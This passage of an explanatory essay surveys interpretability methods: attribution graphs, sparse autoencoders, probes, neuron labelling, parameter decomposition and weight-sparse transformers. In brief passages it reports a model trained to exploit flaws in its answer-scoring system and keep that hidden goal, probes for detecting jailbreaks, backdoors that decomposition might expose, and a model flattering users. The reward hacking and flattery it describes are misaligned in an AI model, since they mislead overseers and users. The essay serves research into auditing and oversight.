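Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, both summed over the layers. In an 18-layer research model, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps, down from 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

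Training these dictionaries takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, using a dictionary with 5 million features and more training data.

A *crosscoder*, a more general relative of the cross-layer transcoder, uses one shared dictionary to reconstruct activations from several layers or from two different models. Anthropic published a preliminary note on the method in October 2024 and has since used it to compare models. For instance, if a feature helps reconstruct a model's activations after safety training but not before, the training may have introduced it.

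### An attribution graph for one prompt

An *attribution graph* maps which features influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in several steps.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head looked.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder and keep the recorded attention patterns fixed.
3. At each layer and token, they add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly on this prompt.
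4. They compute how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, its activation multiplied by the weight between them.
5. They remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

Because everything between the features is now linear, the contributions add up. In an invented example, "Texas" is active at 3 and has a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", so it contributes 1.5. If "say a capital" contributes 0.8 and an error term contributes −0.3, "say Austin" receives a total of 2.0 before its threshold applies.

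Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to make such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorised an association between the two cities.

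In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

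This is good evidence that the state was an intermediate step. It resembles the patching experiments on months, except that the researchers did not have to specify the intermediate step in advance.

The Dallas example was one of the successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from that quarter. They say that even for the published cases, the account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

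### What the graphs leave out

The graph does not explain its error terms, even though they contribute to its features. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features when they used a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% when they used ordinary transcoders. The rest started in error terms.

A dictionary can miss the part of the computation that matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The dictionary's training data probably contained little text like this. A safety team would have the same problem with any attacker who writes unusual prompts.

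Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what a head moved between positions but not why it attended to them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows little more than a connection from the earlier "Sally". It does not explain how an induction head came to attend to that word, although researchers had already worked this out in two-layer models. Similarly, for a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer.

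The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes a researcher needs to explain why a feature is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about a half-familiar name, a researcher has to know why these features were inactive.

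Finally, a replacement model can reproduce an output without using the original's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Cross-layer graphs are readable because they hide repeated steps, but those steps may be part of the model's actual computation. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph cannot show.

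Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

### Does the dictionary contain the model's own features?

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction makes the model worse. When the 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which uses setting the activations to zero as the baseline. Zeroing them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. When all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model were replaced, with no error terms to correct the result, it gave the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. That test excluded the easiest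 tokens.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split the concept among several narrower features, each active on only some of the prompts. Larger dictionaries split features further. A related problem, *absorption*, occurs when a general feature fails to activate on cases covered by a more specific one. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have features of their own. Someone using the general feature to detect mentions of American cities would then miss these two without knowing it.

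Even at a fixed size, an SAE's features depend partly on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

This instability may be less damaging than that figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a much smaller model, with dictionaries an eighth of the size. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to details such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing them hardly affected the model's predictions. Together, they also covered much the same region of activation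 space in every run, so the SAEs differed mainly in how they divided that region. The researchers then built a more stable SAE from features that recurred across runs, without losing reconstruction accuracy.

Stable features could still be the wrong ones. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew the right answer. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On activations from real models, they compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random:

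| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This makes good scores on these tests weak evidence that trained SAEs learn anything useful about a model, but it does not prove that they learn nothing. Interventions like the Texas swap are better evidence, but researchers have to do them one case at a time.

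Two lists made from the same model can differ, and neither is complete or has a natural length. These are serious problems for anyone hoping to make a model safe by listing everything in it.

### A simpler method for detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse on a practical task than linear probes, which need much less compute. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used a *jailbreak*, a text meant to get round the model's refusals. They compared linear probes trained directly on the model's activations with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts to rely less on accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

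The probes were trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on different datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to find synonyms for words in a dangerous prompt. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

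In the comments on the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed that this was a test of SAEs at all. He argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse, because a classifier that depends on few concepts is not guaranteed to generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that this experiment alone would not justify a large change of view, but pointed to other failed applications and to the size of the gap.

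Marks's objection does not apply to one result. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, with no limit on the number of features, on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar data, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

Larger comparisons gave similar results. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper that defends SAEs, describes an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which probes on SAE features did no better than probes on the original activations. Prompting a model to mention a topic also worked better than turning up the topic's SAE feature. Google DeepMind has since deprioritized basic research on SAEs.

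### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In each of them, the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or add it. For example, anyone who can collect examples of harmful requests can train a probe to detect them. An SAE is useful when the researcher does not know which concept matters, because it provides a list of candidates without labelled examples. One of their examples is a study some of them co-wrote, which used SAE features to find what makes people click on news headlines.

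Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

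They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Features for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the flaws were irrelevant. A safety team would want to find this kind of ingrained tendency, but in this case the researchers already knew about the hidden goal.

DeepMind's own project also supports Peng and colleagues' view. Using SAE probes, the team found accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and corrected the data. That correction may have helped the ordinary probes outperform the SAE probes.

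Researchers may be able to make many of these discoveries with simpler methods. Marks notes that ordinary probes can also reveal accidental patterns, and that searching a model's training data by meaning worked well in an exercise where teams had to uncover a hidden goal. Defenders of SAEs are right that the negative results do not test discovery, but they still have to show that SAEs discover things that simpler methods miss. Speed is one argument for SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, an experienced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get a clear overall picture in an hour or two, before further checks.

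Marks assigns only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear may give the same answers on every question that people can check. Nobody could then use labelled answers to train a probe that distinguishes the two. SAEs could plausibly help if their dictionary contained a separate feature for each motive, which researchers could inspect directly.

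### Sparse dictionaries in 2026

Researchers have partly closed the gap in how the graphs treat attention. A July 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses interactions between features to explain where an attention head attends. The research group OpenMOSS went further and replaced both the attention and MLP layers with sparse, more interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt.

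Researchers outside Anthropic can also make graphs with the code announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the library supports open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with up to 4 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that training a cross-layer transcoder takes more computing resources as the number of layers and features grows. That paper also combines the two rival methods, using circuit tracing to study how a model forms the direction that a probe reads.

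The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents early evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether turning it up will change the model's behaviour. The June issue introduces SAEs that work on averages over a whole conversation turn instead of on single tokens and may suit long exchanges better.

Lindsey and colleagues never expected cross-layer transcoders to be the final method. Some researchers now question whether circuit tracing needs a learned dictionary, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those of SAEs.

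## Reading neurons and weights directly

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because they had concluded that a network's own neurons were mostly unreadable. Nick Cammarata, who had helped reach that conclusion, withdrew it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most neurons in modern models make sense as they are, without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. Another group of researchers tries to split up the weights themselves instead of working with neurons or dictionaries.

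### The cat-and-car neuron

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network has more features to represent than neurons, so it uses one neuron for two unrelated features that rarely occur together.

Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone (雷峰网), pointed fox faces, flames and the tapering fronts of cars all activate the neuron, while round shapes make its activation negative. Researchers had missed this partly because their main tool generated pictures that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs that these pictures contained whiskers and fur. Cammarata adjusted the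 tool so that its pictures produced activations closer to those of real images, and he also looked at what made the neuron's activation most negative.

The second classic case comes from a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera symmetrically, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this way.

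### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as an alternative to superposition: a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

This explanation is easy to misuse, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. A chain worked out afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata has better evidence because he followed neurons through training and saw the offshoots appear. But knowing how a neuron developed doesn't mean one could have predicted it. Someone who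 knew the "iy" neuron early in training would hardly have expected it to respond later to "do it yourself".

Cammarata's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata concludes that architectural problems, made worse by weak tools, had made the original neurons hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

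Leiphone reports that in a harsher test, he cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass the layer because it had no residual stream. The ten neurons became broader, rather than becoming the arbitrary mixtures we would expect if a shortage of neurons causes superposition. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

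It is less clear that this counts against superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored extra features only when they were rare. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the toy results arguably predict what Cammarata saw. Squeezing a layer full of rare features, such as people's names, would be a harder test.

Image networks also provide some contrary evidence. Cammarata expects newer architectures to be easier to interpret, but in the large human study described earlier, the newest models seemed harder to interpret than a network from almost a decade before. His better tools might explain the difference. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.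 AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, so this result is weak evidence about modern models.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, so its output can be positive or negative. Each sign is called a *pole* and can have its own meaning. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

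These figures are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Deciding what counts as one job takes judgement. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related offshoots. Some apparent second jobs were errors by the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron also fired where "boat" was about to come next, but the tool didn't show the connection because it used only the preceding text. The percentages change with how many weak activations researchers include and whether they count similar idioms in two languages as one. When Cammarata looked more closely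 at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. He gave a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one, and he is wary of applying a single standard to every neuron. Judging neurons case by case is a reasonable way to explore a network, but it makes the 90% figure hard for others to reproduce.

Researchers can also judge a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of its inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or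 fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

### Testing the labels

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. They traced which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped firings with similar causes and effects into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

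AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* Given a description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulation.* The second model predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Where activations were high, using these predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
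- *Synthesis.* The descriptions were good enough to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests, because random text is rarely about anything close to a neuron's subject. The synthesis result is more impressive, because it goes beyond the examples anyone had collected. The simulation result shows that a good description can lose more than a quarter of what a neuron contributes, even where the neuron fires strongly.

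Neuron descriptions cover strong activations best, so it matters whether the weak ones affect the model's predictions. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the selected expert blocks and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, a modest effect, at least on average. If the loss started at 2.0, for example, this increase would lower the probability of the right token by about 6% on a typical prediction.

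The percentage also depends on which neurons are counted. The experiment left unchanged an additional "shared expert" that the model uses on every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

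inneratom-ai then applied this limit to 23 open models. In each of the four families of *dense* models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
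| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For a person trying to follow the computation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, nobody could read them all to understand one token. Explanations of a particular behaviour can be much smaller, because most of those neurons have nothing to do with it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement that were about as small and faithful as circuits built from SAE features.

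It is also uncertain how far the Goodfire results extend to other texts, and testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents lay behind them.

### 90% or 0.01%

Some people called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, but other researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability against sceptics a year earlier, said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the modular addition network, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that he thinks the essay's claim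 stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right because they are shares of different things. Cammarata counts poles whose strong activations someone can describe, while Hilton is referring to how the parts work together to produce the model's behavior. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons in 32 layers. Each one adds to the residual stream, so it can directly influence any neuron in a later layer. That makes about 102 billion possible connections, not counting the attention heads. Most are probably negligible, but a full set of labels would not show which connections matter.

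Research on arithmetic illustrates the gap. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one heuristic, close to Cammarata's figure. But those labels did not settle how such models add, and Feucht and colleagues needed separate causal experiments to find out how Llama answers questions about months.

Readable neurons would not disprove superposition either. All 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap even if each neuron responds to only one feature. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If a network has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along the diagonals between the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though there are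 enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that what he announced is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons, and suggests that others may represent small groups of neurons that fire together. If so, a learned dictionary would still be useful for combining several neurons into one meaningful unit.

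Labels can be useful even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons chosen by their labels to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they needed no further training or labelled data.

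Cammarata's results suggest that labelling parts is much easier than it seemed in 2023. This weakens the main reason for training a dictionary first. To explain a whole ability, let alone a whole model, researchers still have to work out how the labelled parts combine.

### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, and a single mechanism may use parts of many weight matrices, including those in attention heads. *Parameter decomposition* therefore tries to split the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

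The network that stores five features in a pentagon is a convenient test, because the right answer is known. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The natural split has five components, each of which keeps one column of the matrix and sets the others to zero. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the network stores the point (0.31, 0.95), and the second component alone produces it. Two components that each keep one row would also add up to the original matrix, but the first would give only (0.31, 0), so this input would need both, as would almost all others. The split into columns is better because each input uses less of the network.

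Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, in January 2025. It treats all the weights as one long list $\theta$ and learns components $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ of the same length. In outline, training minimises

$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x;\theta),\ f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c \in K(x)} P_c\big)\Big) + \gamma \sum_{c \in K(x)} S(P_c)$$

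Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $K(x)$ is the small set of components that appear to influence that output most. The function $D$ measures how much two outputs differ. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

The first term makes the components add up to the real weights. The second requires the few selected components to reproduce the output without the rest. These two terms alone would allow a useless solution in which one component is the entire network and the others are empty. The third term prevents this by penalising complicated components. $S$ grows with the number of independent directions in a component's matrices.

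The method recovered the expected components in the superposition toy model. It also separated the functions in small networks that had to compute more functions than they had neurons, including one network that spread the functions over two layers. But it took a lot of compute, because every component was as large as the network. It was also sensitive to its settings, and it chose $K(x)$ using gradients, which only estimate the effect of removing a component.

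Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in June 2025 with *stochastic parameter decomposition*. It splits each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, such a piece takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. A small additional network predicts the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece for the current input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

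$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 gets a random strength, and the output must stay nearly the same whatever that strength is. Training also pushes the importances down, so a piece keeps a high value only if the network needs it.

Weakening the unimportant pieces by random amounts is a stricter test than deleting them all at once. If two pieces cancel each other, for instance, removing both does no harm but weakening only one changes the output, so the method has to count them as important. In the toy models, the method recovered the known mechanisms more accurately than its predecessor and worked on slightly larger networks. It still splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards.

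Parameter decomposition is attractive for safety work because its pieces have to add up to nearly all of the original weights, whereas an attribution graph can lose part of a computation in its error terms. Suppose a model has a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data used for the decomposition. The decomposition might not isolate the backdoor in its own piece, and no input in that data would reveal what it does. But the pieces would still include the backdoor's weights, so a safety team could at least see that part of the network had no known function.

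The method is still far from doing this for a frontier system. In November 2025, Christensen and Riggs adapted it to transformers. In a toy model with an induction head, it recovered the expected two steps. They also applied it to GPT-2 small and found pieces corresponding to concepts such as golf and basketball, but finding some recognisable pieces is much less than accounting for all of them. GPT-2 small also has only 124 million parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has trillions.

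## Training models that are easier to take apart

Developers could train a model whose parts are easier to separate, instead of splitting up a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI by forcing almost all of a model's weights to zero.

In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, every neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. In a *weight-sparse* model, each neuron has only a few connections, and the total number of connections is limited. Training is therefore less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, and researchers have fewer connections to trace.

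### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They gave an on/off switch to every *node*, which is either a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. An optimiser set the switches to minimise

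$$\text{loss on the task} + k \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

where $k$ sets the price of a node. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation over the training text. The result is the smallest circuit the optimiser can find that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, these circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of circuits in a dense model that predicts text about as well. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

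### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, as in `print("hello")`, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
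2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think they could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

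A second circuit decides whether a list should end in one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Because the average falls as more tokens are added, the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat. For example, two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

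Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete, unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists. They also made it treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Their explanation predicted failures that nobody had been looking for, which is strong evidence for it. Long lists even caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

The bracket circuit is already harder to isolate, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without task-specific data. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day of work. In a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the post by leogao (2025) that announced the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals,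 which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect such circuits to be extremely large and say that researchers may need automated tools to understand them.

### When pruning invents a circuit

Pruning can also produce a neat circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. Like Gao and colleagues, he found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue the text with "when" after a girl's name and "is" after a boy's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this task. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

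Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. Yet pruning often produced circuits that chose the opposite gender to the second name, and these failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

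The optimiser controls thousands of switches and is rewarded only for finding a small circuit that does well on the task, so it can exploit side effects of switching nodes off, such as removing two parts that used to cancel each other. In the comments, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to restore and tries to make the circuit fail.

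Drori blames the pruning and says his results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. He also set discarded nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. His objection applies less to the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues tested its predictions on the unpruned model. But it weakens the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure depends on pruning to find circuits that the models really use.

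Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from". They then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

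By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small dense model. Those two models differ in many other ways, including their training data. Drori's models allow a fairer comparison because the sparse and dense versions have the same architecture and training text. In those, 9.6% of the sparse model's weights passed and 1.5% of the dense model's. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more meaningful. Still, most of the nonzero weights failed the test, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear meaning that such a rule can't express.

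### Who would pay for a weaker model?

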